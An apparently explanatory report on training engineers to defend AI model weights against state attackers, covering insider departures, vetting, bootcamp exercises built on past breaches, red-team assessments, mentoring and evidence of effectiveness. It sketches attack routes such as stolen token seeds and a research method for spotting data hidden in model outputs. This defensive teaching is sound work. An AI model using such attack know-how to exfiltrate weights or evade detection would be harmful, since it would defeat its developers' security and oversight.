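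The legal limits on monitoring employees differ between countries and sometimes between states. An employer may be free to log every access to its own servers yet have no right to search an employee's phone or read private messages. Trainees should consult an employment lawyer before they collect anything, and write down what each record is for and when they will delete it. They also need a rule for whistleblowers, because an employee who gathers documents to report wrongdoing can trigger the same alerts as a thief. From ISL2 upward, RAND includes protection for people who report security concerns.

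### A case: the researcher who is leaving

The trainee is responsible for security when a researcher who helped develop an unpublished training method resigns. She will start at a competitor in two weeks, and nothing suggests she has done anything wrong.

Most of the useful precautions should already be in place. The trainee should have a current list of who knows the method and where its code and documents are stored. The researcher should have signed an agreement that identifies the method as secret, and should have worked on it only on company devices. Logs should go back far enough to show her normal activity. Ideally, she never had access to the other methods that make this one most valuable. Each copy of the main documents could also carry a mark identifying its reader, so that a leaked copy can be traced.

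With that in place, the trainee can act in this order:

1. Reduce her access the same day to what she needs for handing over her work.
2. Compare her recent downloads and transfers with her usual pattern, and ask her about anything odd before drawing conclusions.
3. Collect her devices, and have her confirm that no company files remain in personal accounts.
4. Go through the method with her and state which parts are secret, since people who leave often don't recognise what they know as proprietary.
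5. Close her remaining accounts and building access when she leaves, and ask the company's lawyers whether to write to her new employer.

Every step should apply to everyone who leaves a similar job. The second step matters because theft can come before the resignation. In 2025 American prosecutors accused a former employee of a large technology company of uploading its confidential technical information before leaving to start his own firm.

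If the preparation wasn't done, the trainee has few good choices. Without older logs, nobody can tell whether the departing employee copied anything last month. Searching her personal phone may be illegal, and accusing her without evidence will lead her colleagues to hide their own plans to leave.

No measure can remove the method from her memory. She can honour every agreement and still steer her new team away from experiments she knows will fail. The competitor may learn something even from what she chooses to work on first. California, where several frontier developers are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still applies, but it can be hard to prove that she used a secret rather than her general skill. The developer can offer her good reasons to stay, and it can use the method quickly while it still has an advantage.

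The trainee's final report should say what the departing insider probably took with her and how long it will remain valuable. A report in which the trainee claims to have prevented the loss entirely should fail.

### Does strict security drive researchers away?

Researchers can often choose between employers, and many value open discussion. They would face heavy demands at RAND's upper levels. At ISL4, they would have to report relationships that might expose them to pressure, seek approval for foreign travel, and submit papers and some online posts for review. At ISL5, they could work on secrets only at secure sites and might have to live there. If such rules make people resign, they cause the same kind of leak as in the case above, because people who leave take their knowledge of the methods with them.

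The rules could also lead to suspicion of foreigners. RAND's ISL5 limits certain secrets to people cleared by a single country, for example "cleared U.S. persons". Guidance reprinted in the SL5 standard lists citizenship and nationality as possible criteria for screening outside developers. Even a good monitoring system would leave room for prejudice. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of them a spy, and its system wrongly flags 1% of honest staff each year. Investigators would then have about 20 innocent people to consider and might be tempted to start with those who have foreign names.

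One reply is that most developers don't need these rules yet. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect little disruption from ISL2 and compare ISL3 to what defence contractors and other regulated companies already do. Nevo's answer to the wider worry about slowing down is optionality. He proposes a two- to three-year national programme in which American agencies would develop the tools for SL5 without necessarily using them all at once. Two agencies would design a staff screening process that protects sensitive systems without making hiring too slow. Government red teams would also test developers every quarter, sometimes using an insider's login.

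A developer can keep its options open by building a secure data centre and leaving it half used, but it can't postpone vetting in the same way, because the employees who would fail or refuse it may already know the secrets. Nevo also says that better screening may require exceptions to employment law, and cites the rules for nuclear facilities as a precedent. Such exceptions would remove some of employees' protection against unfair treatment, so employees would need a right of appeal, and the screening would need outside oversight.

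Nationality is a poor guide to insider risk. Montes and Hanssen were American citizens who had passed government vetting. Some employees face a real risk that a foreign state will threaten relatives within its reach, but a company can respond with confidential help and two-person approval without excluding anyone. American law also generally forbids discrimination by national origin, with narrow exceptions for national security. Trainees should base restrictions on the access a job gives and investigations on what a person did.

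These replies are convincing up to ISL3 and for much of ISL4. They don't fully answer the objection at ISL5, where a single-country rule would exclude good researchers even if the company applied it tactfully. Whether the protection justifies that loss depends on how many people would leave and how many spies the rule would stop, and there are no good figures for either. A course should teach ISL2 and ISL3 as working practice. It should present the strictest rules as decisions for a company's leaders to make after hearing from the researchers who would have to follow them.

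## How can trainees practise against a state-level attacker?

An engineer can learn most defences from documents, but recognising a state's operation takes practice, and a realistic opponent is hard to arrange. The people who know most about such attackers learned it in classified work, and developers keep the details of the systems that trainees will defend private. A course also can't match the scale of a state's operation. An attacker in RAND's fifth class employs 1,000 people for several years, while 12 trainees on a one-week course have about a quarter of a person-year between them. Trainees can therefore practise only parts of the problem, and each course format covers different parts.

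### One past breach a day

The Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security builds each day around one security control. According to AI Security Forum, which runs it, the day opens with a lecture or discussion, usually about a well-known incident in which the control was missing. Participants then work on the control in pairs for seven hours, with help from teaching assistants. Some evenings end with an optional tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary incident. The core syllabus takes ten days.

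| Day | Control | Past incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mapping routes of attack | Target data breach, 2013 |
| 2 | Remote attestation | Stuxnet, 2010 |
| 3 | Confidential computing on AI chips | None named |
| 4 | Hardware isolation against side channels | Meltdown and Spectre, 2018 |
| 5 | Checks on the software supply chain | XcodeGhost, 2015 |
| 6 | Verifying every request for access | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 |
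| 7 | Dividing a network into small segments | NotPetya, 2017 |
| 8 | Credentials bound to one device | RSA SecurID, 2011 |
| 9 | Detection and response in several layers | Democratic National Committee, 2015 |
| 10 | New defences in hardware and software | None named |

Seven of the eight incidents are real attacks, and the eighth, Meltdown and Spectre, is a pair of processor flaws that researchers discovered. Governments, investigators or journalists have blamed states for at least four of the seven attacks: Stuxnet, NotPetya, and the intrusions at RSA and the Democratic National Committee. Attestation and side channels, which were not in the Singapore outline, each get a full day. In seven hours, trainees can get a small version of a control working and see it fail a few times, which they can't do in a lecture.

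### Would device-bound credentials have stopped the RSA attack?

RSA, an American security company, sold SecurID tokens, small fobs that protect a login in addition to a password. *The RSA Hack, Ten Years On* (Ladkin, 2021) explains that the fob displays a six-digit number that changes about every 60 seconds. The fob and the computer system the user logs in to both calculate this number, using the same algorithm and the same secret value, called a seed. A guess has a one in a million chance of being right, but anyone with the seed can calculate the number.

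In 2011 intruders copied the seeds for RSA's SecurID tokens. Ladkin attributes the theft to a Chinese state actor, and *The Story of the 2011 RSA Hack* (Schneier, 2021) also calls the hackers Chinese. RSA at first said the theft would not allow a direct attack on the tokens, but later had to replace them. Darknet (2011) concluded that SecurID had given no more protection against these intruders than a password.

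With a device-bound credential, the user and the server don't share a secret. A security chip in the user's laptop creates a pair of keys and never releases the private one. At login, the server sends a random number, the chip signs it, and the server checks the signature with the public key. Anyone who copies the server's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

Trainees could test this in four steps:

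1. Build a login server that shares a seed with each token.
2. Copy the seeds, and use one together with a stolen password to log in as somebody else.
3. Replace the seeds with key pairs held in security chips, and repeat the theft.
4. Take control of the rightful user's laptop and log in from there.

The third step should fail for the attacker and the fourth should succeed. The control would have protected RSA's customers from the stolen seeds, provided the manufacturer kept no copies of the private keys. It would have protected RSA itself much less, because the intruders got in when an employee opened an infected email attachment, so they were already working from an authorised computer. Binding credentials to devices might have made stolen passwords harder to reuse elsewhere on the network, but isolating the seeds would probably have helped more. According to a former RSA employee quoted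 in a reader's comment under Schneier's post, one server on the internet-connected network was linked, through a firewall, to the place where RSA kept the seeds.

The Stuxnet pairing is weaker. Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges by altering the industrial controllers that ran them. Engineers often program such controllers from Windows computers with no internet connection, according to the *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* by the security company Symantec. Attestation could have exposed the infection if someone had regularly checked the software on those Windows computers against a list of exact approved fingerprints. A looser check that accepted any properly signed program would have missed at least part of it, because Stuxnet used a driver signed with a compromised certificate from the chip maker Realtek, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers'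 methods.

Organisers choose these pairings with hindsight, which makes the defender's job look easier than it is. A state that finds one route closed has the time and money to look for another. To correct for this, the lab could use the last hour to give each finished control to a different pair of trainees and ask them to reach the same target by any route. In the RSA exercise, they should soon find the route through the laptop.

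### Other ways to practise

The alternatives range from a meeting room to a purpose-built data centre.

| Method | Setting | Main cost | What it trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A past breach and its control | Classroom lab | Instructors, and a new lab each day | Building one defence and finding its limits |
| One AI deployment, attacked and defended all week | Small copy of an AI service | Preparing the target and repairing it overnight | Seeing how separate weaknesses combine |
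| Cyber range | Isolated network of dozens of machines | Months of expert work per scenario | Detection and teamwork under pressure |
| Tabletop exercise | Meeting room | Writing the scenario, and participants' time | Decisions and communication |
| Imitation of a known group | Range or working network | Skilled attackers, for days or months | Recognising that group's habits |
| Site visit | Working data centre | A few hours and the operator's consent | Noticing physical weaknesses |
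| Mock high-security data centre | Purpose-built site | Construction and special hardware, probably the highest of all | Working under SL5 rules |

The Singapore organisers planned to return to the same AI deployment over several days. Trainees then face the consequences of their earlier decisions, since a password they left in a file on Tuesday may let the attackers in on Thursday. But they see less variety than they would in a course with a new breach every morning.

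Cyber ranges are expensive mainly because someone has to write the attacks. Singapore's armed forces use one for CIDeX, a large exercise in defending critical infrastructure. The office part of the 2025 network had 46 machines. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that preparing two routes of attack for a three-day scenario took up to 30 person-months of expert work. A small bootcamp couldn't afford that for a dozen people, but it could borrow a range and an old scenario.

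A borrowed range would also differ in some respects from the network of an AI data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work in an ordinary company may not keep up with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Deciding whether to contain an intruder is also harder, because stopping the machines wastes expensive computing time. Trainees can practise that decision cheaply in a tabletop exercise. The organisers tell them that one server in a month-long training run has sent data to an unknown address, and the trainees have an hour to decide whether to stop the run, whom to tell, and what evidence would change their minds.

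Instructors who want to imitate a known group start from public reports. Salt Typhoon, for example, is a hacking group linked to China that compromised more than 80 telecommunications companies. Cisco's threat research team, Talos, reports that the group relied on tools already present on network devices, which leaves defenders little unfamiliar software to find. MITRE ATT&CK lists specific techniques the group used, such as copying a device's configuration to obtain credentials. A red team can repeat these steps on a few routers in an afternoon while the blue team looks for them in the logs.

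Imitating a known campaign trains people against methods that defenders have already discovered. Cisco Talos found no new flaws in Cisco products during the Salt Typhoon campaign, and the older flaws mentioned in other reports had fixes. Trainees who catch an imitation of Salt Typhoon have probably practised for SL3 or part of SL4. An operation of the fifth class would use methods that nobody has described, so trainees also need exercises in which they look for odd behaviour without a list of known signs.

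On a site visit, trainees can learn what a diagram leaves out, such as where deliveries wait and whether anyone accompanies the technician who replaces a failed drive. They can look for weaknesses but can't test them on a working site. A mock data centre would let them run those tests. According to a profile of Lisa Thiergart published by MATS, an AI safety research and mentoring programme, her team at the SL5 Task Force is building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. The prototypes are for testing designs, and it is unclear whether trainees will ever get to use them.

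A class can already practise on paper. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* divides a site into Red Zones, where protected information may be present, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. Trainees could take one routine task, such as installing a software update or replacing a broken chip, and trace it from the loading dock to the model weights. At every boundary, they would write down who approves the step and what an attacker posing as the supplier would try.

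### Shortening a two-year intrusion

Organisers usually tell the blue team when the attack will start, so trainees don't practise finding an intruder who is already inside. Instructors can give them that practice with a year of logs containing a few traces of an old intrusion. Some sets of logs should contain no intrusion, because analysts also have to learn when to report that they found nothing, and how confident to be.

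The closest published example with working staff is SILENTSHIELD, a programme of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CISA (2024) describes an assessment of a large federal agency that lasted about eight months in 2023. A red team imitated a state's hackers for roughly the first five months without warning the network's defenders, then spent the other three working with them to improve detection.

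The defenders never noticed the red team during the first phase, even when a faulty tool sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon. The team got into one part of the network through an unpatched web server and into another by tricking an employee with an email. It then found a former employee's password file, which included two passwords for powerful accounts, both unchanged for more than eight years. From there it took over the whole Windows network and moved on to partner organisations. After reaching its first goals, the team began to imitate less skilled groups, hoping that someone would react.

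The red team's attack required no methods years ahead of public knowledge, so it is better evidence about missed basic protections than about SL5. The red team left its traces in place so that defenders could reconstruct the attack. The defenders could see its full extent only by combining records from individual machines, internal traffic, outgoing traffic and logins. A course could reproduce that investigation from prepared logs in two or three days, at a small fraction of the cost of the original exercise.

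### What studies of exercises have measured

SILENTSHIELD shows that a red team can find gaps in an experienced organisation. It covered one agency and had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the exercise improved the defenders.

CIDeX 2025 provides a larger sample. Tung and colleagues built a system that uses language models to find and test routes of attack, and say that it cuts preparation from months to days. Six blue teams each faced two scenarios written by people and one based on the system's attacks, without knowing which was which. Of the 129 participants, 75 gave usable answers to a questionnaire the next day. They rated how much they felt they had learned, how engaged they were, and how believable and how challenging each scenario was. The average differences between human-written and generated scenarios were below 0.05 standard deviations on all four measures.

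The generated attacks were much simpler. They took over three or four machines, compared with 11 and 28 in the human scenarios, and had no way to stay in the network after a restart. Tung and colleagues suggest that simpler attacks may be enough for training. But staying in the network is much of what distinguishes a state's operation, and the participants' ratings did not reflect its absence. Organisers who judge an exercise by such ratings could remove the most relevant part without noticing.

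Other studies of working staff also rely on participants' opinions. *CyberSecurity Challenges* (2021) evaluates attack-and-defence games for industrial software developers, held in Germany, China, Turkey and online. More than 200 people took part across 15 events, and 95 of them answered the survey, including 14 from academia. One set of questions asked whether they felt prepared to write secure code afterwards, which doesn't show whether the code they wrote was secure.

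*Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) recorded 76 students working in 23 teams during tabletop exercises in the Czech Republic and Estonia. Each team worked through up to 18 steps, and researchers could compare its progress with its emails. A fifth of the completed steps involved no email, so communication records alone would miss part of a team's work.

None of these studies followed participants back to work to see whether they detected real intruders sooner. The review *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) notes that training research measures engagement and how much people remember. The studies therefore support modest choices, such as using generated attacks to save preparation time, but they don't show which format best prepares someone to defend model weights.

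Feedback is easy to improve in the meantime. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) reports that participants in large exercises, such as NATO's Locked Shields, get feedback that is brief or late. A small course can set aside the last afternoon for the red team to replay its attack with the logs open, while the blue team still remembers what it was thinking.

### What developers and agencies could release

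Incident reports would help most quickly. According to Ladkin, people involved in the RSA breach spoke to *Wired* only after their ten-year confidentiality agreements expired, so a trainee in 2012 could not have studied the case in detail. CISA, by contrast, publishes accounts of its red teams' work in coordination with the organisations they attacked. One account covers the SILENTSHIELD case, and another, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, covers a critical infrastructure organisation that had asked for the test. Both omit the organisation's name but explain how the red team got in and what the defenders missed.

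Developers could do the same for their own exfiltration tests, after a delay long enough to fix the flaws. They could also give courses a small working copy of their training software, loaded with worthless weights, and a sample of real logs with names removed. Trainees could use these to learn what normal activity looks like at a developer. They need to know this before they can spot anything abnormal, and it is hard to invent.

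Reference architectures, which are designs that others can copy or criticise, are becoming available. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a site for running AI models. The site could withstand advanced state attackers and, RAND says, can be built now with proven technology. The design strictly separates systems and connects some of them through data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. Speakers at a July 2026 workshop, whose agenda NIST (2026) published, presented the SL5 overlay, along with a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

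NIST's draft guidance on AI data centres, SP 800-239, would suit a half-day exercise. The legal summary *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* says the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by the data centre's operator, its tenants and the model's owner. A class could assign 20 security tasks to the three parties and look for any that each party assumed another was handling.

Some knowledge of how state attackers work will stay classified, so agencies could reserve a few places in their own exercises for people outside government who work on AI security and hold clearances. That would leave out most foreign trainees and many others who have never needed a clearance. To reach more people, an agency could have a cleared instructor write an exercise based on classified cases, then release it after checking that it reveals no sources. Trainees would practise against realistic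 attacker behaviour without learning who the real attackers were or how the agency knows about them.

### Can the training help attackers?

At least one training programme may have taught people who later worked with a state-level attacker. SentinelOne's *Malicious Apprentice* traces two men tied to Salt Typhoon back to a 2012 student competition run by Cisco's Networking Academy, where they did very well. Salt Typhoon later broke into networks through Cisco equipment. ITPro's *Researchers claim Salt Typhoon masterminds learned their trade at Cisco Network Academy* reports that the academy has trained more than 200,000 students in China.

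Two out of 200,000 is a weak argument against teaching people to run networks, and able students could have learned the same material elsewhere. The academy was also teaching ordinary network administration, so banning lessons on attack would not have prevented this. A course on protecting model weights is more sensitive because of who attends. Its material may be public, but an intelligence service would benefit from meeting a class of 12 people who will soon work at developers, auditors and data centres. A spy in the class could learn who works where and who is unhappy, and might gain their classmates' trust by the end of the week.

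The usual safeguards mainly concern attack techniques. Instructors use flaws that already have fixes, keep attacks on isolated machines, and forbid testing anything without the owner's permission. Under the rules in *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, the announcement for the London class, participants could replicate a major attack for their final project only in a controlled environment, and could break into systems only with explicit permission. Tung and colleagues published their method and prompts but withheld the source code because others might have turned parts of it into a ready-made attack tool.

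These precautions are easy to take and seem sufficient for published methods, which a state already has. Details of a particular developer's defences need stricter handling. A guest speaker should describe a made-up company, and an exercise built on real logs should go only to people the developer has approved. Organisers can also keep the list of participants private and tell the class on the first day that one of them might be reporting to someone else. The warning also prepares trainees to take the same care with colleagues once they have access to real weights.

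## How should mentoring be organised?

An experienced engineer can finish a bootcamp with plenty of ideas but no guidance on which ones matter. A mentor can provide that guidance and introduce the engineer to employers. Suitable mentors are rare and most have urgent work of their own, so organisers have to plan around the little time mentors can give.

### What a mentor adds

Someone with ten years in network security needs help choosing a problem, not lessons in the subject. Published lists provide some of that help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts to rank the field's most important and most cost-effective tasks, partly to help newcomers. A national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage ranked first for importance, confidential computing fourth, and tamper-resistant hardware for model weights eighth.

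An engineer can't write a national deterrence strategy in their spare time, and for the other tasks, a ranking doesn't show which ones suit their skills and hours or which ones somebody tried last year and gave up. Three of the paper's authors also work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits, and they disclose that several recommendations could expand its market. Mentors have interests too, and one who works for a developer will tend to suggest that developer's problems. This is often an advantage, because somebody is then waiting for the result.

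A mentor who has faced capable attackers can also correct an engineer's threat model, and one such correction could help more than all the meetings that follow. If the engineer proposes spending four months on encrypting stored checkpoints, for example, the mentor may point out that a state would rather copy the weights from a research machine, where they are already decrypted.

Mentors can also give references. MATS, the research and mentoring programme, sends referees its own questions, according to its *Frequently asked questions*, and Anthropic checks references for its security fellowship. A manager at a bank can confirm that an engineer is honest and competent, but probably can't judge how they think about foreign intelligence services, as a mentor who has read their work for four months can. In a field of dozens or low hundreds of people, the employer may well know the mentor personally.

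### The Heron fellowship

Heron's fellowship is for experienced security professionals who may want to keep their jobs. According to the listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, it lasts four months and is mainly remote. Fellows work 8 to 30 hours a week in small teams with expert advisers. They need a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but no experience with AI. Each team aims to produce a publishable result, an open-source prototype or a technical report. Heron pays stipends of $1,000 to $2,000 per stage and covers conference travel, and fellows can use shared offices in London, Tel Aviv and San Francisco.

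A second listing, *AI Security Fellowship*, names three project areas: the security of AI infrastructure, attacks on models, and technical AI governance. It also mentions computing resources and help finding jobs. Both listings carry a notice that an AI system generated their text, so small details may be wrong. Applications closed around New Year 2026, and it is unclear what the teams have produced since.

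Apart Research, a partner in the fellowship, asks applicants to rank three projects and to state how many hours they can really work and when. Their availability matters because time zones limit when people can meet. Six in the evening in London is ten in the morning in San Francisco, so people with ordinary day jobs in those cities can only meet at weekends. London and Tel Aviv are two hours apart, so people there can also meet on weekday evenings.

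A team of three, each working the minimum of eight hours a week for 16 weeks, puts in 384 hours, about as much as one person working full-time for ten weeks. Three people working 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, the usual length of MATS, would put in 1,440. A part-time team should therefore take on a small project, such as testing a published defence on a new model, and leave inventing new defences to people with more time.

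Fellows would also need income besides the stipend, because even the higher payment for a whole stage is about half of what Anthropic pays its security fellows each week.

### Other forms of mentoring

In the last week of the 2025 London bootcamp, participants could build a defence or carry out a test attack with a mentor's help. With only a week available, the mentor's main job is to keep the project small.

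MATS offers much more time. MATS's *Keri Warr* describes a "stream", or group of projects, led by an infrastructure security engineer at Anthropic. The topics come directly from SL4 and SL5, and include supply chains, confidential computing and preventing the theft of weights. Applicants need some experience in software engineering, security and machine learning, and preferably depth in two of them. They must also be willing to choose work that will be useful within 12 months over work that looks impressive. Other streams suit different people. MATS's *Krishnamurthy Dvijotham (Dj)*, for instance, describes a stream on testing and specifying the behaviour of AI agents, which has little to do with guarding weights.

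Warr's stream produced *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, the proposal to check a model's answers for hidden data. Three MATS fellows wrote it with Warr and an academic. They designed a separate server that works out which words the model would have produced from the same random seed without tampering, and flags answers that differ. They estimate that, with this check in place on a model with 30 billion parameters, an intruder could hide data in less than 0.5% of the outgoing information. Stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about 1 terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. They tested the method only on openly available models of up to 30 billion parameters.

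Anthropic's fellowship runs for four months at 40 hours a week, and Warr is among its possible mentors too. The security company Trail of Bits has a one-year fellowship for original research and new tools. It considers the fellowship suitable for doctoral candidates and recent graduates, which makes it a poor fit for most people in mid-career. SPAR, a part-time remote programme for people who want to work on risks from AI, is easier to combine with a job. According to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*, participants choose to work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months and present their work at the end.

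Reading groups require the least from a mentor. Jason Clinton offered one in 2023 covering the first five months of a training programme for his own team. According to IT Revolution's *Jason Clinton*, he led infrastructure security for Google's Chrome browser before becoming Anthropic's head of security that year. He warned that the discussion would be too fast for anyone without a few years' experience of production systems. BlueDot Impact's online *AI x Cyber Reading Group* began in February 2026, a week after OpenAI and Anthropic released models that seemed much better at security work.

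In a secondment, an employer lends an engineer to another organisation for a time. Examples in this field seem to be rare. In *Selected for DOE SCGSR Award*, Oygenblik, a doctoral student, describes the closest one, his 12-month placement at a US national laboratory that works on energy. One of his tasks is to recover an AI model's weights from a snapshot of a machine's memory, so that investigators can examine a system whose inner workings they don't know.

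| Form | Mentors and trainees | Time | Product | Possible with a full-time job? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Heron AI Security Fellowship* | Expert advisers for each small team | 8–30 hours a week, four months | Paper, prototype or report | Yes, at the lower end |
| Final project, London bootcamp | A mentor for each project | One full-time week, after three weeks of classes | A defence, or a test attack | Only with four weeks' leave |
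| MATS, Warr's stream | One mentor to three fellows on the paper above | 12 weeks, normally full-time | Paper, preferably with working code | Hardly |
| Anthropic | At least five mentors; number of fellows unpublished | 40 hours a week, four months | Usually a paper | No |
| Trail of Bits | Unpublished | One year | Original research and tools | Unlikely |
| SPAR | Varies by project | 5–20 hours a week, three months | A research project | Yes |
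| Reading group | One leader to a whole group | Five months in Clinton's case | None | Yes |
| Secondment | Usually one supervisor to one trainee | Several months, full-time | Work for the host | Yes, if the employer agrees |

The main options for someone who can't leave a job are Heron, SPAR and a reading group. Heron's fellowship is the best match for an experienced security engineer. A reading group is a sensible first step for people who aren't sure they can spare eight hours a week.

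### How many fellows can 20 mentors take?

A mentor who meets a team of three for two hours a week over 16 weeks spends 32 hours, or about 11 per fellow. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists at least one hour a week with a mentor, or at least 12 hours over 12 weeks, so each arrangement takes about the same amount of a mentor's time per fellow. Fellows in a team get more mentoring, because each can attend all 32 hours.

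The mentor also has to write a project proposal, interview candidates and read drafts. If these tasks double the mentor's hours, each round takes 64 hours, or a little over a week and a half of full-time work.

Twenty mentors with one team each can take 60 fellows per round. A year has room for two rounds with time for selection in between, so the pool could take 120 fellows a year if every mentor did both. One round is more realistic for people with demanding jobs. Sixty fellows would still be a lot, since Chaver estimated that only about 120 people had done significant work on the field's main problems. Finding 20 mentors would be hard for the same reason, because they would make up one in six of those people.

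The pool can grow if former fellows return as mentors. With *M* mentors this year, each taking three fellows, next year's number is

*M* × (1 + 3*r* − *d*)

where *r* is the share of fellows who come back to mentor a team the following year, and *d* is the share of mentors who stop. The table gives the number of fellows per year if each mentor does one round.

| Assumption | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
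|---|---|---|---|---|
| No former fellow mentors, and nobody stops | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| One fellow in ten returns, and nobody stops | 60 | 78 | 101 | 132 |
| One fellow in ten returns, and one mentor in five stops | 60 | 66 | 73 | 80 |

If one mentor in five stops each year, the programme needs one fellow in 15 to return just to stay the same size.

Expecting fellows to return as mentors after a year may be optimistic. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 work, was a MATS mentee in 2023 and led research teams elsewhere before getting her own MATS stream. A fellow who started with 15 years of security experience could be ready much sooner than a recent graduate. SPAR accounts for differences in experience by letting senior researchers propose any AI safety project but requiring junior graduate students and MATS scholars to stay close to their own research.

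Former fellows could also take over most of the meetings, while a senior mentor spends half an hour a week with each team to check its threat model and direction. Each senior mentor could cover four teams in two hours a week. Five senior mentors and 20 former fellows could therefore supervise the same 60 fellows as 20 senior mentors working without them. With all 20 senior mentors, the programme could take 240 fellows per round, but it would need 80 former fellows to run the teams, which is more than the whole first class. It would also train far more people than outside organisations could probably hire.

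### Mentors whom nobody can spare

The people who know most about defending model weights against state attackers work for developers and intelligence agencies, and both have good reasons to keep them on their own work rather than let them mentor. A developer that is still finishing SL3 may lose more when a senior engineer takes time away to mentor than it gains from someone else's research project.

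Programmes already compete for the same few people. Warr is on both MATS's and Anthropic's lists. Nicole Nichols, Vijay Bolina and Dan Lahav advise AI Security Forum and also co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. If several programmes each announce a pool of 20 mentors, they may be counting some people twice.

The mentor's employer also gets work in return for the mentor's time, however. A team of three working the minimum hours puts 384 hours into a project, and the mentor puts in 64. If the project was worth doing anyway, the employer gains as long as an hour of a fellow's work is worth more than a sixth of an hour of the mentor's. That seems likely for an experienced engineer on a well-chosen problem, but unlikely for someone who spends the first two months learning basic concepts such as what a checkpoint is. This is a good reason to admit experienced people and teach them the basics of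 AI before the mentor's hours begin.

Organisers can also protect those hours. MATS employs research managers who track each fellow's progress, help when someone gets stuck, and assist with grant applications. An earlier MATS page on Warr's stream describes a preference for working asynchronously, with frequent small corrections or, given some notice, a thorough review. A mentor can do this on a train or in the evening. Programmes for part-time fellows should probably copy both practices, and name a deputy for weeks when an incident at work takes up all of the mentor's time.

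Secrecy is harder to manage, because even an offhand "nobody would do it that way" from a former intelligence officer may reveal something classified. Gekker and colleagues want governments to share classified threat intelligence with developers. If that happens, more potential mentors will know how states attack but not be free to talk about it.

Mentors can give much useful advice without sharing confidential information. They can choose a public problem, ask the fellow to justify each assumption, and recommend published cases. The paper on hidden data shows that an engineer at an AI developer can supervise work on weight theft using models that anyone can download. MATS's *Asymmetric Security* describes another way to work without confidential material. Its mentor, Zainab Ali Majid, used to investigate large breaches and now leads a stream that builds realistic tests of AI systems for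 security work. Most of the relevant data is private, but someone who has seen real breaches can judge whether an invented one is believable.

Weekly private conversations with a developer's engineer also give a spy a chance to elicit confidential information. Mentor and fellow should agree at the start on a written list of subjects they won't discuss, so that the mentor can decline a question without accusing anyone.

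People who have left a developer or an agency, such as Bolina, Google DeepMind's former security chief, may have more time to mentor. But their confidentiality agreements still apply, and their knowledge of a fast-changing field goes out of date. Mentors could also come from the SL5 work, which brought together more than 100 specialists from developers, American intelligence agencies and elsewhere. A fifth of them would be enough to fill the pool of 20.

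### Research projects or supervised work?

Most of these programmes end in a paper or a prototype, but a defender's daily work includes deciding whether an alert is real, persuading a research team to give up access it likes, and keeping an old system running after its builder has left. The method for detecting hidden data, for example, also flags ordinary bugs. Its inventors regard this as a benefit, and it may be one. But whoever runs the system at a developer will have to work out quickly which alerts indicate theft, and writing the paper gives a fellow little practice at that.

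A developer's fellowship doesn't necessarily provide the practice either. Anthropic's fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, not the company's own systems. This is sensible because a visitor with four months' access to real weights would be an insider risk.

Clinton's programme at Google came closer. Trainees spent five months on theory, during which they were also meant to practise on their own. They then sat in on security reviews, where a security team questions the people building a system. The whole programme took 18 months. Clinton called it a success, and his team defended a real product against state-backed groups, but he was judging his own programme. Its length suggests that four months of evenings is unlikely to produce an independent defender.

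Trainees can get supervised practice on open-source software without access to anyone's secrets. GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security* describes a fund that gives maintainers money, security tools and expert guidance to improve software people already use. A fellowship could do the same for the packages that AI developers rely on to train and run models, which would also close real routes into the developers' systems. Fellows would have to agree changes with the maintainers, avoid breaking other people's programs and deal with complaints afterwards.

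Supervised work is probably the better preparation for someone who will defend systems at SL2 or SL3, because the methods exist and the difficulty is applying them every day. Research is better preparation for SL5, since no AI company yet has a working SL5 site where a trainee could learn. Trainees preparing for SL4 need both. An engineer might spend a fellowship testing a design for restricting access to weights, then help run a similar system at a data-centre operator or a developer.

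A secondment could provide that second part. The host should start the engineer on work away from the weights, such as reviewing suppliers' software, investigating alerts from office computers, or running exfiltration tests with dummy files. It could widen the engineer's access after the same vetting as permanent staff. The two employers would have to agree beforehand on what the engineer may take home. A bank has little reason to lend anyone, but a cloud company that hosts a developer's weights might be willing to, since the engineer would return with an understanding of its customer's security.

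A secondment that takes half a day of a supervisor's time each week for six months uses about 104 hours per trainee, almost ten times the 11 hours per fellow in a team project, although the host gets a full-time worker in return. Programmes could use team projects to choose people for secondments. If six of a year's 60 fellows were clearly suited to defending systems, giving each a six-month secondment would take about 620 hours of senior staff's time, roughly as much as the weekly meetings for the whole class.

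## What evidence is there that the training works?

Training takes mentors and instructors away from defending real systems, so organisers have good reason to check whether their trainees improve. Very few have published evidence of improvement.

A course can succeed in four ways: participants may be satisfied with it, know more afterwards, do better on realistic tasks, and later do work that makes real systems safer. Funders pay for the last of these, but success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. An engineer can enjoy the course, pass a quiz on confidential computing and still overlook an unprotected backup. Another may become highly skilled but return to a job at a bank that doesn't involve protecting model weights.

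### What the programmes have reported

The AI Security Bootcamp seems to have published no results for its London or Singapore class. The *AI Security Bootcamp Singapore call for applications* mentions the London class only as the first run of the course. The San Francisco class is too recent to have results.

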